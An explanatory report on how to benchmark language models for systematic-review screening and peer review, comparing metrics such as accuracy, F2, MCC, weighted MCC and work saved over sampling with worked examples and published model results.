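# How to Measure Whether Language Models Can Review Science: Benchmarks and Metrics for Literature Screening and Peer Review

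## What are scientific review tasks, and what must a benchmark of them show?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do two jobs called reviewing. One is screening search results to decide which belong in a systematic review, a study that gathers and assesses all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance. The other is peer review, which means judging one paper's correctness, novelty and importance, usually before publication. A screener applies written rules to thousands of short records, while a peer reviewer reads a single paper at length and has to decide what matters in it. Researchers test LLMs on both jobs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, but they disagree about how much the scores prove.

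### From search to synthesis

A systematic review starts from a question and a list of eligibility criteria. Cochrane (2022), an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, uses the example of whether helmets prevent head and facial injuries in cyclists. The participants are cyclists, the intervention is a helmet, and the eligible study design is the randomised controlled trial, in which participants are assigned to treatment at random. The reviewers turn these concepts into search terms, using as many wordings as they can think of, and search several databases. Cochrane advises them to miss as few relevant studies as possible, and accepts that the search will also return many irrelevant ones.

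A literature search returns a set of records. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a widely adopted guideline for reporting systematic reviews, defines a record as the title or abstract (or both) of a report indexed in a database. A report is a document about a study, such as a journal article, and one study may have several reports. Cochrane's standards treat the study as the unit of interest, so a system that misses one of three articles about a trial may still find the trial through the other two, but a benchmark that counts records will score the miss as an error.

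The reviewers then screen twice. They compare each title and abstract with the criteria, then fetch the full text of those that pass and apply the criteria again. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, and the team to agree in advance on how it will resolve disagreements. A second person is desirable but not mandatory for screening titles and abstracts.

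Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, built a benchmark from their own review, which began with a search that returned 42,981 records. Title-and-abstract screening left 1,819 records. The researchers obtained full texts for 1,012 of these, and 888 papers went on to the next stage. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that people spend about 89 seconds on each record. At that pace, one person would need about 1,060 hours to screen the titles and abstracts from this search.

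Next, the reviewers extract data from each included study, recording who took part, what the researchers measured and found, and who paid for the work. They also judge how far bias may have distorted the results. Finally, they synthesise the findings, either in prose or in a meta-analysis, which pools the effect estimates of several studies into one.

An LLM can help at several of these steps, and the form of its answer varies. For screening, the simplest output is a single decision to include or exclude. Huotala and colleagues describe some alternatives: a probability between 0 and 1, a rating on a fixed scale, or a separate verdict on every criterion. A probability or rating becomes a decision only once somebody picks a threshold, and moving the threshold changes the results without any change in the model. Separate verdicts need a rule that combines them, for example:

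(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

Here IC stands for an inclusion criterion and EC for an exclusion criterion. Under this rule, one wrong verdict is enough to exclude a relevant paper. Some workflows also have the model write an overall decision, which can contradict its own verdicts, for instance when the decision comes before them in the output.

Data extraction produces facts, some of which are easier to check than others. Zabaleta and Lin's six fields range from the year of publication, which is either right or wrong, to a study's limitations, which could be stated correctly in several ways.

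### A paper's way through peer review

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of peer review. Authors submit a paper, several reviewers write reports on it, and the authors reply in a rebuttal. The reviewers then discuss the paper. Someone more senior writes a meta-review, which draws the reports together, and the venue accepts or rejects the paper. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers) make the initial decisions together with their own seniors. Reviewers don't have to agree, but when they are unanimous, they are seldom overruled.

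A reviewer's report covers much more than errors. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers to assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality includes whether the paper is technically sound and whether the evidence supports its claims, and significance includes whether other people are likely to build on the results. The standard also depends on the kind of paper, so something missing from a paper is not necessarily a flaw. Reviewers should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, but the same gap could be enough to reject a paper that claims a practical improvement.

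LLM systems for peer review also produce several kinds of output. Before 2023, according to Wu and colleagues, most work dealt with narrower tasks, such as predicting whether a venue would accept a paper or what score a reviewer would give it. Later systems read the whole manuscript and write a full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the AI conference AAAI that returns a synopsis, a summary of the review, detailed strengths and weaknesses, and references, but no score or recommendation. Other systems output a rating or just a list of flaws. A rating is easy to compare with a human rating, but lists of flaws are harder to compare because two competent reviewers can describe the same weakness in different words, or can each find a real weakness that the other misses.

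### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has four parts: items, reference labels, a metric and a system under test. In screening, an item is a record together with the review's criteria, and in peer review it is normally a paper. The reference label is the answer, usually a human decision, with which the benchmark compares the system's output. For a record, the label may be the original reviewers' decision to include or exclude it. For a paper, it may be human reviews or a list of planted errors, which the benchmark's makers added deliberately. The metric turns the comparison into a number.

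A benchmark always tests a model together with its workflow, which consists of the prompt, the criteria, the tools, the number of calls, any voting or thresholds, and any human checks. This workflow can be large. The AAAI system, for example, converts each PDF into text and then runs five stages that look for problems in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can execute Python code in two of those stages and search the web in another. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

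A simple program can check an include/exclude decision against its label, but comparing two paragraphs of criticism is harder, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another system's output matches the reference answer. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes the general method as giving a powerful LLM a prompt with judging instructions. Older automatic metrics measure the overlap of words or meaning between two texts, and Wu and colleagues point out that these can penalise valid feedback for its phrasing. LLM judges handle paraphrase better but have biases, for instance towards longer answers or a particular style. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 models as judges, found that a judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased by the order of the answers. Such errors affect the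 scores of the systems being graded.

A number from such a test is useful only if it supports some conclusion about real reviewing. This report calls that property benchmark validity.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the psychological term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability being tested. They reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself. A score can misrepresent the ability when the benchmark also tests something unintended. For example, a strict scoring program marks a model wrong if it judges a paper correctly but fails to answer with a plain yes or no. Zabaleta and Lin guard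 against this in full-text screening by having a second model convert free-form answers into yes or no.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Most screening metrics are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table of a system's decisions sorted by whether they agree with the reference labels. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 50 are relevant, and the system includes 100.

| | System includes | System excludes | Total |
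|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 60 (false positives) | 890 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four basic ratios follow from these counts:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the system finds: 40/50, or 80%. One minus recall is the lost evidence, here 20%.
- Precision is the share of the system's inclusions that are right: 40/100, or 40%.
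- Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of irrelevant records that the system correctly excludes: 890/950, or about 94%.
- Prevalence is the share of all screened records that are relevant: 50/1,000, or 5%.

Prevalence describes the pile of records and has nothing to do with the system, yet it has a strong effect on precision. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

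If recall and specificity stay the same as in the example but prevalence falls to 1%, precision falls to about 11%. If prevalence rises to 50%, precision rises to about 93%, although the system is no better at telling the two kinds of record apart. Prevalence varies this much in real datasets. In the 24 software-engineering reviews that Huotala and colleagues use, the share of included papers ranges from 1% to 100%. Two of the reviews contain no excluded papers, so specificity is undefined for them.

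Some outputs fit none of the four cells because the model gives no usable answer. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) recommend counting these as inclusions, since a human would have to look at them in a real review.

Some of these terms also apply to peer review. A true positive is a real error that the system reports, a false negative is a real error that it misses, and a false positive, or false alarm, is something it reports as an error that isn't one. True negatives would be the things a paper gets right, which have no natural count, so a benchmark that asks for a list of flaws can measure recall and precision but not specificity.

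### Why a missed study usually costs more

When a screener wrongly includes a record, somebody reads it at the next stage and discards it. Rechecking the 60 false positives in the table would take about an hour and a half at 89 seconds each, and longer if the reviewers had to read full texts. Nobody rechecks a wrongly excluded record, so the study's evidence never reaches the synthesis unless reviewers find the study another way, such as through the reference list of an included paper.

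Madeyski and colleagues express this asymmetry as a ratio, and consider it plausible that one missed record is as bad as ten false positives. At that ratio, the 10 missed records in the table count as much as 100 false positives, so they outweigh the 60 in the table. The ratio is a judgement, and Madeyski and colleagues want the people who will use the review to make it. Missed records may matter less in a scoping review, which maps what research exists, than in a formal systematic review. False positives still matter, because a system that passes nearly every record saves almost no work.

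Missing an eligible study does not always harm a review. *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* traced nine eligible studies that cheaper screening methods would have excluded from one review. All nine had contributed only to the review's descriptive part, not to its main quantitative or qualitative analysis. But a screener cannot know beforehand which studies will matter. In peer review, it is less clear whether misses or false alarms are worse, since a missed error can lead to a false result being published and a false alarm can get a sound paper rejected.

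### What researchers disagree about

The choice of metric is the most technical of three disputes. Many screening studies report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, even though a system that excluded every record in the table would score 95%. Giving more weight to recall better reflects how much each kind of error matters, but someone must then decide how many false positives are acceptable, and that decision can change which system ranks first.

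Researchers also disagree about the labels and tasks that benchmarks should use. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) note that the gold standard for automated screening usually comes from human reviewers, who also include and exclude papers wrongly. A system that disagrees with the label may therefore be right. In peer review, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) objects that most evaluation has measured how well LLMs imitate human reviews, and proposes testing whether they detect contradictions inserted into conference papers. These inserted errors have definite answers, but they may not resemble the mistakes authors make, and finding errors is only part of what NeurIPS asks of a reviewer. Biswas and colleagues similarly complain that existing benchmarks cover limited aspects of reviewing, such as specific error types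 or the similarity of scores to human ones.

Published scores usually carry a model's name, but they also depend on the prompts, thresholds and tools used with it, so two teams can get different scores from the same model. An editor choosing a finished product can test the whole system without needing to know how much each part contributes. Someone comparing how well two models review has to hold these settings and tools constant, and even then they may suit one model better than the other.

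## Why can an accurate screening model miss most of the relevant papers?

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, has a simple formula:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Here TP and TN stand for true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN for false positives and false negatives. Published results include a case much like the earlier example, in which a system scored 95% by excluding every record.

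Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming literature screening*, tested 18 models on three finished medical reviews. The largest review, on the economics of physiotherapy, had 4,501 usable records, of which 4,329 were irrelevant. They reported that the models classified 4,294 titles and abstracts correctly on average, with scores ranging from 4,130 to 4,329. A program that rejected every record would have matched the highest score. The lowest score came from llama3.1:8b, which did find relevant papers.

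### One review, four models

Madeyski and colleagues reconstructed the results of four of these models from the published counts. All four are open-weight models that newer ones have long since replaced. The F2 and balanced-accuracy rows below are calculated from the same counts.

| | gemma:7b | mistral-nemo:12b | llama3-Athene:70b | llama3.1:8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers found (of 172) | 0 | 0 | 47 | 82 |
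| False positives | 0 | 3 | 82 | 281 |
| Lost evidence | 100% | 100% | 73% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 96.17% | 96.11% | 95.40% | 91.80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MCC | undefined | −0.005 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| WMCC (weight 10) | undefined | −0.014 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Cost at 10:1 | 1,720 | 1,723 | 1,332 | 1,181 |

Accuracy falls from left to right, while the number of relevant papers found rises from 0 to 82. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick gemma:7b, which included no papers. The last row is the number of false positives plus ten times the number of missed papers, and llama3.1:8b has the lowest total of the four.

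Delgado-Chaves and colleagues intended the model to be a second reviewer alongside a human, with a further check to settle disagreements, so a paper that the model wrongly excluded would stay in if the human included it. In this role, each correct decision is one record that a human second reviewer no longer has to read. That leaves 368 of the original 4,662 records, which cuts the reading by 92%. But a program that rejected everything would cut it by 93%, even though it would never catch a paper that the first reviewer had missed, and catching those papers is much of the reason for having a second reviewer.

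In one case from the same study, accuracy fell as screening improved. The models judged each criterion separately, and a record passed only if every verdict was positive. The researchers then replaced this rule with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained to combine the verdicts. The new system found more relevant papers and had a higher MCC, but average accuracy on the physiotherapy review fell from 92% to 74%.

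Madeyski and colleagues could recalculate all this only because the original study published a confusion matrix for every model. In their survey of 29 papers on LLM screening, including that study, seven (24%) gave full matrices and three (10%) reported MCC, while 17 reported accuracy. These percentages are rough because the sample came from two earlier reviews and the team's own informal searches. Five of the papers claimed to measure savings in work, but none included a penalty for missed studies. Without one, a model that misses more studies can look best. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work in title-and-abstract screening (76% to 99%) but had the lowest recall (77% to 89%).

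### F1, F2 and balanced accuracy

F1 combines precision and recall, and leaves out true negatives altogether:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 therefore gives a model no credit for correctly excluding irrelevant papers, and a model that finds no relevant papers scores zero. But F1 counts missing a relevant paper and including an irrelevant one as equally bad. In the table, llama3.1:8b found 35 more relevant papers than llama3-Athene:70b but included 199 more irrelevant ones, and their F1 scores are almost equal (0.307 and 0.312).

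F2 gives more weight to recall. It belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable parameter β, in which a missed paper has β² times the weight of a false positive in the denominator. With β = 2,

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

This puts llama3.1:8b clearly ahead, at 0.39 against 0.29.

F2 can rise even when most of the changed decisions get worse. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B screen 2,048 records, 71 of them relevant, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching raised F2 from 0.37 to 0.46, but of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 improved and 85 got worse. The trade may still be a good one if finding relevant papers matters enough, but readers can't tell from the F2 scores alone that there was a trade.

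Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Some studies, including *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), report balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for a model that rejects everything and for one that includes everything. Relevant and irrelevant papers each contribute half the score, however few there are, so a missed paper counts for more when relevant papers are rare. In the physiotherapy review, one missed paper lowers balanced accuracy as much as 25 false positives do. At a prevalence of 1%, the ratio would be 99 to 1. Researchers who report balanced accuracy have therefore chosen how much a missed paper counts relative to a false positive, though they may not have meant to.

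A model with high balanced accuracy can also leave reviewers with many irrelevant records to read. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) asked three small models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to rate records from 0 to 100. In a review of vitamin supplements for COVID-19, where 0.9% of records had passed the original title-and-abstract screening, the models reached balanced accuracies of 89% to 91% with a threshold of 50. Precision at that threshold was no higher than 16% in any of the study's three reviews, so at least five of every six inclusions were wrong. Balanced accuracy is low, however, for a model that includes almost everything. In a review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 99.7% but correctly excluded only about 13% of the irrelevant records, so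 its balanced accuracy was 56%.

### What MCC corrects

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures the correlation between a system's decisions and the reference labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random decisions score about 0. If a model includes no papers, the denominator is zero and MCC is undefined, which is why gemma:7b has no score. Some papers change the scale. Madeyski and colleagues found a software-engineering study that had converted MCC to a range from 0 to 1. On that scale, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0.638 and 0.767 on five datasets, which is equivalent to 0.276 to 0.534 on the standard scale.

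Delgado-Chaves and colleagues reported MCC alongside PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), which equals 2 × accuracy − 1 and so has the same weakness as accuracy. The two hardly correlated across models, and the researchers concluded that they capture different aspects of performance. GPT-4o had the best average MCC, while mistral:v0.2 had the best average PABAK. On PABAK, GPT-4o mini tied with llama3.2:3b, whose predictions Madeyski and colleagues describe as extremely poor on all three reviews.

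Researchers disagree about how well MCC copes when relevant papers are rare. Madeyski and colleagues call it reasonably robust to imbalance. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, conclude the opposite after examining classifiers tuned to maximise it. They simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping groups and lowered the share of positives from 30% to 1%, without changing how hard the groups were to tell apart. When they chose the cut-off with the highest MCC at each step, recall fell from 76.7% to 31.5%. When they instead maximised an F-score with β = 1.5, which favours recall, it fell from 87.1% to 42.9%. A screener cannot get a good MCC by ignoring all the relevant papers, but one tuned to maximise MCC at a realistic prevalence may still miss most of them.

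### Adding a weight

MCC also treats the two kinds of error symmetrically. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version, WMCC, which multiplies TP and FN by a weight *w* before applying the formula:

WMCC = *w*(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(*w*TP + FP)(*w*TP + *w*FN)(TN + FP)(TN + *w*FN)]

With *w* = 1, the weighted score is ordinary MCC. With *w* = 10, it is the MCC the model would get if the pile held ten copies of every relevant record. In the four-model table, llama3-Athene:70b and llama3.1:8b both have an MCC of 0.29, but their weighted scores are 0.40 and 0.48, respectively.

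The team also recalculated results for nine models from 2024 and 2025 on the 24 software-engineering reviews that Huotala and colleagues use. MCC is undefined for the two reviews with no excluded papers. Among the other 22, the model with the highest accuracy differed from the one with the highest MCC in 11 reviews, and the models with the highest MCC and WMCC differed in 12. The most striking case was a review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant.

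| Model | Relevant papers found | False positives | Accuracy | Lost evidence | MCC | WMCC (weight 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 94.4% | 63.3% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 1.9% | 0.093 | 0.228 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the best accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini the best MCC and GPT-4o the best WMCC. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than GPT-4.1 mini's, but GPT-4.1 mini found 100 more relevant papers. Recall alone would favour GPT-4.1 nano, which found 20 more relevant papers than GPT-4o but also included 5,855 more irrelevant ones.

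### Who sets the weight?

In a live review, the people who will use it should choose the weight, meaning how many times worse a missed study is than a false positive. Madeyski and colleagues also want them to set the largest acceptable share of lost evidence in advance. A benchmark usually has no such users to consult, so they recommend reporting results over a range of weights, with 10 as a common reference point, though they admit they have no independent rationale for 10. One paper in their survey used a weight of 30.

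Their sensitivity analysis supports the default weight of 10 less than they suggest. For the 12 reviews in which MCC and WMCC pick different models, they calculate the weight at which the WMCC winner overtakes the MCC winner. The median is about 2.7 and the maximum about 6.4, which they take as evidence that 10 is conservative. But in these reviews, by definition, one model wins at a weight of 1 and another at 10, so the switch had to happen somewhere in between. The analysis shows that a fairly small weight is enough to change the choice of model, but not that 10 is the right weight.

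A weight of 10 in WMCC also doesn't mean that one missed paper is as bad as ten false positives. In the 9,695-record review, GPT-4o has a higher WMCC than GPT-4.1 mini at weights above about 3.3. If one instead adds the false positives to the weighted misses, as in the cost row of the first table, GPT-4o is better only at weights above about 7.2. The two measures can rank systems differently even at the same weight. In another reanalysis, of ChatGPT-4's ratings of 134 records, a stricter cut-off missed two more relevant papers and avoided 18 false positives. At a weight of 10, the stricter cut-off had a slightly worse sum (177 against 175) but a much better WMCC (0.330 against 0.195). Madeyski and colleagues attribute the higher WMCC to the additional true negatives, but these are the same 18 records that the sum already counts as avoided false positives.

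Taken literally, the simple cost can also imply that a team should throw its search results away rather than screen them by hand. In the physiotherapy review, rejecting every record has a cost of 1,720 at 10:1, while including every record, which leaves humans to read them all, has a cost of 4,329. Including everything has the lower cost only when a missed paper counts for more than about 25 false positives, so anyone who thinks manual screening is worthwhile in a review like this one must set the ratio higher than 10.

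### Answers that are neither include nor exclude

Evaluators have to decide how to count outputs that contain no usable decision before they can calculate these scores. Some models in the 18-model study added a sentence before the requested format, which caused the program reading the answers to fail. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues left such records out of the confusion matrices. Sciurti and colleagues gave invalid answers a rating of 0, which amounts to a decision to exclude. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) repeated the query and counted the record as an inclusion if the model kept failing.

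Madeyski and colleagues recommend the last rule, which counts unclassified records as included, because a human has to read them anyway. In a benchmark, each unclassified record then becomes a true positive or a false positive, depending on its label. Counting it as excluded could lose a relevant study because of a formatting fault. Dropping it from the evaluation makes the test easier, especially if a model tends to fail on the hardest records.

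The choice made little difference for these models. The matrix for llama3-Athene:70b lacks five records, all irrelevant, so counting them as inclusions would raise the model's false positives from 82 to 87. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave invalid answers to only 0.1% to 0.3% of records in the tests by Sciurti and colleagues. The rule matters more for systems that leave records undecided on purpose. For example, *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) accepts an automated decision only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the same label. If undecided records count as inclusions, a model that never gave a usable answer would have perfect recall, which is a reason to report the rate of unusable answers separately, as Madeyski and colleagues also recommend.

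### The same models at two prevalences

Sanghera and colleagues tested six models on all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. They repeated the original searches and removed records without abstracts, which left 119,695 records. Only 271 of these were on the reviews' final lists of included studies, a prevalence of 0.23%. To develop prompts, they made a smaller set of 800 records by combining those 271 with 23 excluded records from each review, which raised the prevalence to 34%.

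On the small set, precision reached 0.927. That was GPT-4 Turbo, which also lost almost 40% of the eligible records, and the researchers did not run it on the full set. The five models that they did run there had precisions between 0.004 and 0.096. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same prompt both times, shows why:

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 800 records | 119,695 records |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.819 | 0.823 |
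| Specificity | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Precision | 0.925 | 0.096 |
| F1 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.893 | 0.903 |

The model's precision fell because the full set has many more ineligible records, not because the model became worse at telling them from eligible ones. A false-positive rate of about 2% produces some 2,100 false positives in the full set, against 223 correct inclusions. Specificity even rose a little, and without that rise precision would have been only about 0.05. MCC, which the study doesn't report, works out at about 0.81 on the small set and 0.28 on the full one. Madeyski and colleagues offer rough categories for judging MCC, based on the software-engineering results, that put anything above 0.38 in the top third. By that guide, the same model with the same prompt would be in the top third on the small set and the middle third on the full one.

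Telling the model how rare relevant records are does not seem to help. Hida and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini the true inclusion rates of five reviews, which ranged from 2.9% to 53%. When the models judged one record at a time, the added information changed between 0.5% and 6.3% of decisions, and they found no evidence of better performance.

### Humans and ensembles on the Cochrane records

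Three human researchers also screened the 800 records for Sanghera and colleagues. Their recall was 0.720, 0.745 and 0.775, and their precision was about 0.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than all three on both measures, and GPT-4o had a recall of 0.911 with a precision of 0.818. This is evidence that the models could match people who had only the abstract and the written criteria, but it doesn't show that they could match the original Cochrane teams, who knew their subjects. Those teams have a recall of 100% in the study only because their final decisions were used as the labels. Nobody repeated the human screening on the full set.

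The researchers then combined models in pairs. A parallel pair includes a record if either model does, and a series pair includes it only if both do. The study's abstract mentions perfect recall and a precision of 0.145 in the same sentence, but no pair achieved both on the full set. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in series had a precision of 0.145 but missed 31% of the eligible records. Four parallel pairs had perfect recall, and all of them contained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt that pushed it heavily towards inclusion. That model already found every eligible record on its own, with about 69,000 false positives, and a second model in parallel could only add more. The best of the four pairs correctly excluded 41.8% of all records, practically the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo alone.

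These ensembles also show how WMCC behaves at very low prevalence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6% of the eligible records in parallel and 21% in series. With a weight of 10, WMCC is about 0.50 for the parallel pair and 0.65 for the series pair, so the series pair ranks higher even though it loses over three times as many eligible records. Even when each eligible record is counted ten times, eligible records make up only about 2% of the weighted total, so false positives still dominate the score.

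Whether that ranking is wrong depends on how much screening time a team would spend to find one more eligible paper. The parallel pair found 40 more eligible papers but produced about 4,800 more false positives, or roughly 120 for each additional paper. At the 89 seconds per record cited earlier, checking those 120 takes about three hours. A team that screens all the search results by hand reads far more, about 440 records for each eligible paper.

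## What do recall at fixed precision and work saved at fixed recall measure?

Accuracy, MCC and WMCC all score a single set of decisions. When a system outputs probabilities, ratings or a ranking of records by likely relevance, those decisions depend on the cut-off. Comparing systems at arbitrary cut-offs can make a lenient system look like a good one, so evaluators usually hold one quantity constant and compare the systems on another.

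### Reading down a ranked list

The simplest measures fix the number of records that people read. Recall at *k* is the share of relevant records in the top *k*, and precision at *k* is the share of those *k* records that are relevant. *Mirror Matching* (2021), which tested a ranking method for medical reviews, used both with *k* set to 10, 20 and 30. These cut-offs are low for a team that wants to find nearly everything. If a review has 100 relevant papers, even a perfect ranking has a recall of only 30% after 30 records. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) mentions a version in which *k* grows with the number of relevant records.

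Other measures fix the recall or the precision. Precision at fixed recall is a system's precision at the cut-off where it reaches a set recall, such as 95%. Zabaleta and Lin report it at recalls of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95. Recall at fixed precision is the highest recall a system reaches while its precision stays at or above a set level.

Another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), summarises all cut-offs at once. The curve plots recall against the share of irrelevant records let through. *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation in the Medical Domain* (Kusa, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of how AUC can mislead. Model A quickly finds over 60% of the relevant papers but passes 80% only near the end of the list. Model B starts slowly but finds every relevant paper by the time it has let through 35% of the irrelevant records. Model A has the higher AUC, but only model B would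 save a review team much work.

### Work saved over sampling

Cohen and colleagues introduced work saved over sampling (WSS) in 2006, and Kusa counts almost 40 publications that have used it since. It is the share of records that nobody has to read once the system has reached recall *r*, less the share that people could have skipped by reading in random order:

WSS@*r* = (TN + FN) / *N* − (1 − *r*)

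Here *N* is the total number of records. Someone who reads a random 95% of the records skips the other 5% and finds 95% of the relevant papers on average, so a random order scores about 0.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a system selects 95 of the relevant records along with 1,900 irrelevant ones. The reviewers read 1,995 records and skip 8,005, so WSS@95% is 0.8005 − 0.05, or 0.75. Specificity is 8,000/9,900, or 0.81. Precision is only 95/1,995, or 4.8%.

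WSS and specificity are closely related. With prevalence *p* and specificity *s*, the true negatives number *s*(1 − *p*)*N* and the false negatives (1 − *r*)*pN*. Putting these into the formula gives

WSS@*r* = *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p* − (1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)(*s* − (1 − *r*))

Once the recall is fixed, specificity is the only part of this that depends on the system. A perfect system (*s* = 1) scores *r*(1 − *p*), and the worst possible one (*s* = 0) scores −(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). The distance between the two is 1 − *p*, so rescaling WSS to run from 0 to 1 leaves

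(WSS − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) = *s*

Kusa proves this and recommends reporting the true negative rate at fixed recall (TNR@*r*) when comparing systems across several reviews. A random order has a TNR of 0.05 at 95% recall, not 0.

Researchers rescale WSS because its maximum differs between reviews. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth, 2022) lists the maximum for 23 public datasets. It ranges from 69% for a review of diabetes drugs, in which 27% of the records are relevant, to 94% for a review of muscle relaxants, in which 0.5% are. Kusa and colleagues conclude that comparing or averaging WSS across datasets makes no sense.

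That seems a little too strong. Average WSS is still the average share of reading saved, but it gives less weight to reviews with many relevant papers. In practice the difference can be small. When Kusa converted the results of seven older systems on 15 reviews to TNR@95%, only the fifth and sixth systems swapped places, and their WSS scores had been nearly equal (0.3351 and 0.3348). The distortion would be larger in a benchmark that mixed reviews where 1% of the papers were relevant with reviews where 50% were.

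Researchers still use both measures. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations* (2026) reports WSS@95%. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports specificity, among other metrics, and notes that it is equivalent to normalised WSS. The two are equivalent only at a fixed recall, since a system that rejects every record has perfect specificity but zero recall.

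### Fixed precision is a different test in every review

The precision formula can be rearranged to show what share of the irrelevant records a system may let through if it is to reach recall *r* at precision *P*:

1 − *s* = *rp*(1 − *P*) / [*P*(1 − *p*)]

SESR-Eval, a benchmark built from software-engineering reviews, uses a target of 95% recall at 50% precision. A system with 95% recall meets this target if it lets through no more than 0.96% of the irrelevant records at 1% prevalence, or 23.75% at 20% prevalence. If it always let through 5%, it would miss the target by a wide margin at 1% prevalence and meet it easily at 20%, so a score for recall at fixed precision means little without the prevalence.

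Precision at fixed recall also depends on prevalence. The system in the worked example has a precision of 4.8%, but with the same recall and specificity in a pile where 20% of the records were relevant, its precision would be 55%. Kusa suggests rescaling precision between its lowest and highest possible values, as with WSS. But the rescaled score equals precision multiplied by specificity, so it still depends on prevalence. For this system, it would be 0.04 in the first pile and 0.45 in the second.

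Within a single review, precision is useful because it shows how many records the team reads for each relevant one, which is 21 at a precision of 4.8%. It also distinguishes between very selective systems better than TNR does. If the system in the example let through only 95 irrelevant records, its precision would be 50% and its TNR 0.990. Removing those 95 would double the precision but raise the TNR by only 0.01. For this reason, Kusa thinks precision-based measures may suit the final stage of screening, when people check full texts.

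### A yes or no gives one point

All of these measures need a system with an adjustable cut-off, but in many LLM studies the model gives only an include-or-exclude decision. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models in August 2025 on 500 records from a review of urban green space and mental health in low- and middle-income countries. The human reviewers had included eight of the 500.

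| Model | Relevant papers found (of 8) | 95% interval for recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 67.6–100% | 0.858 |
| Mistral Large (24.11) | 8 | 67.6–100% | 0.697 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 52.9–97.8% | 0.876 |
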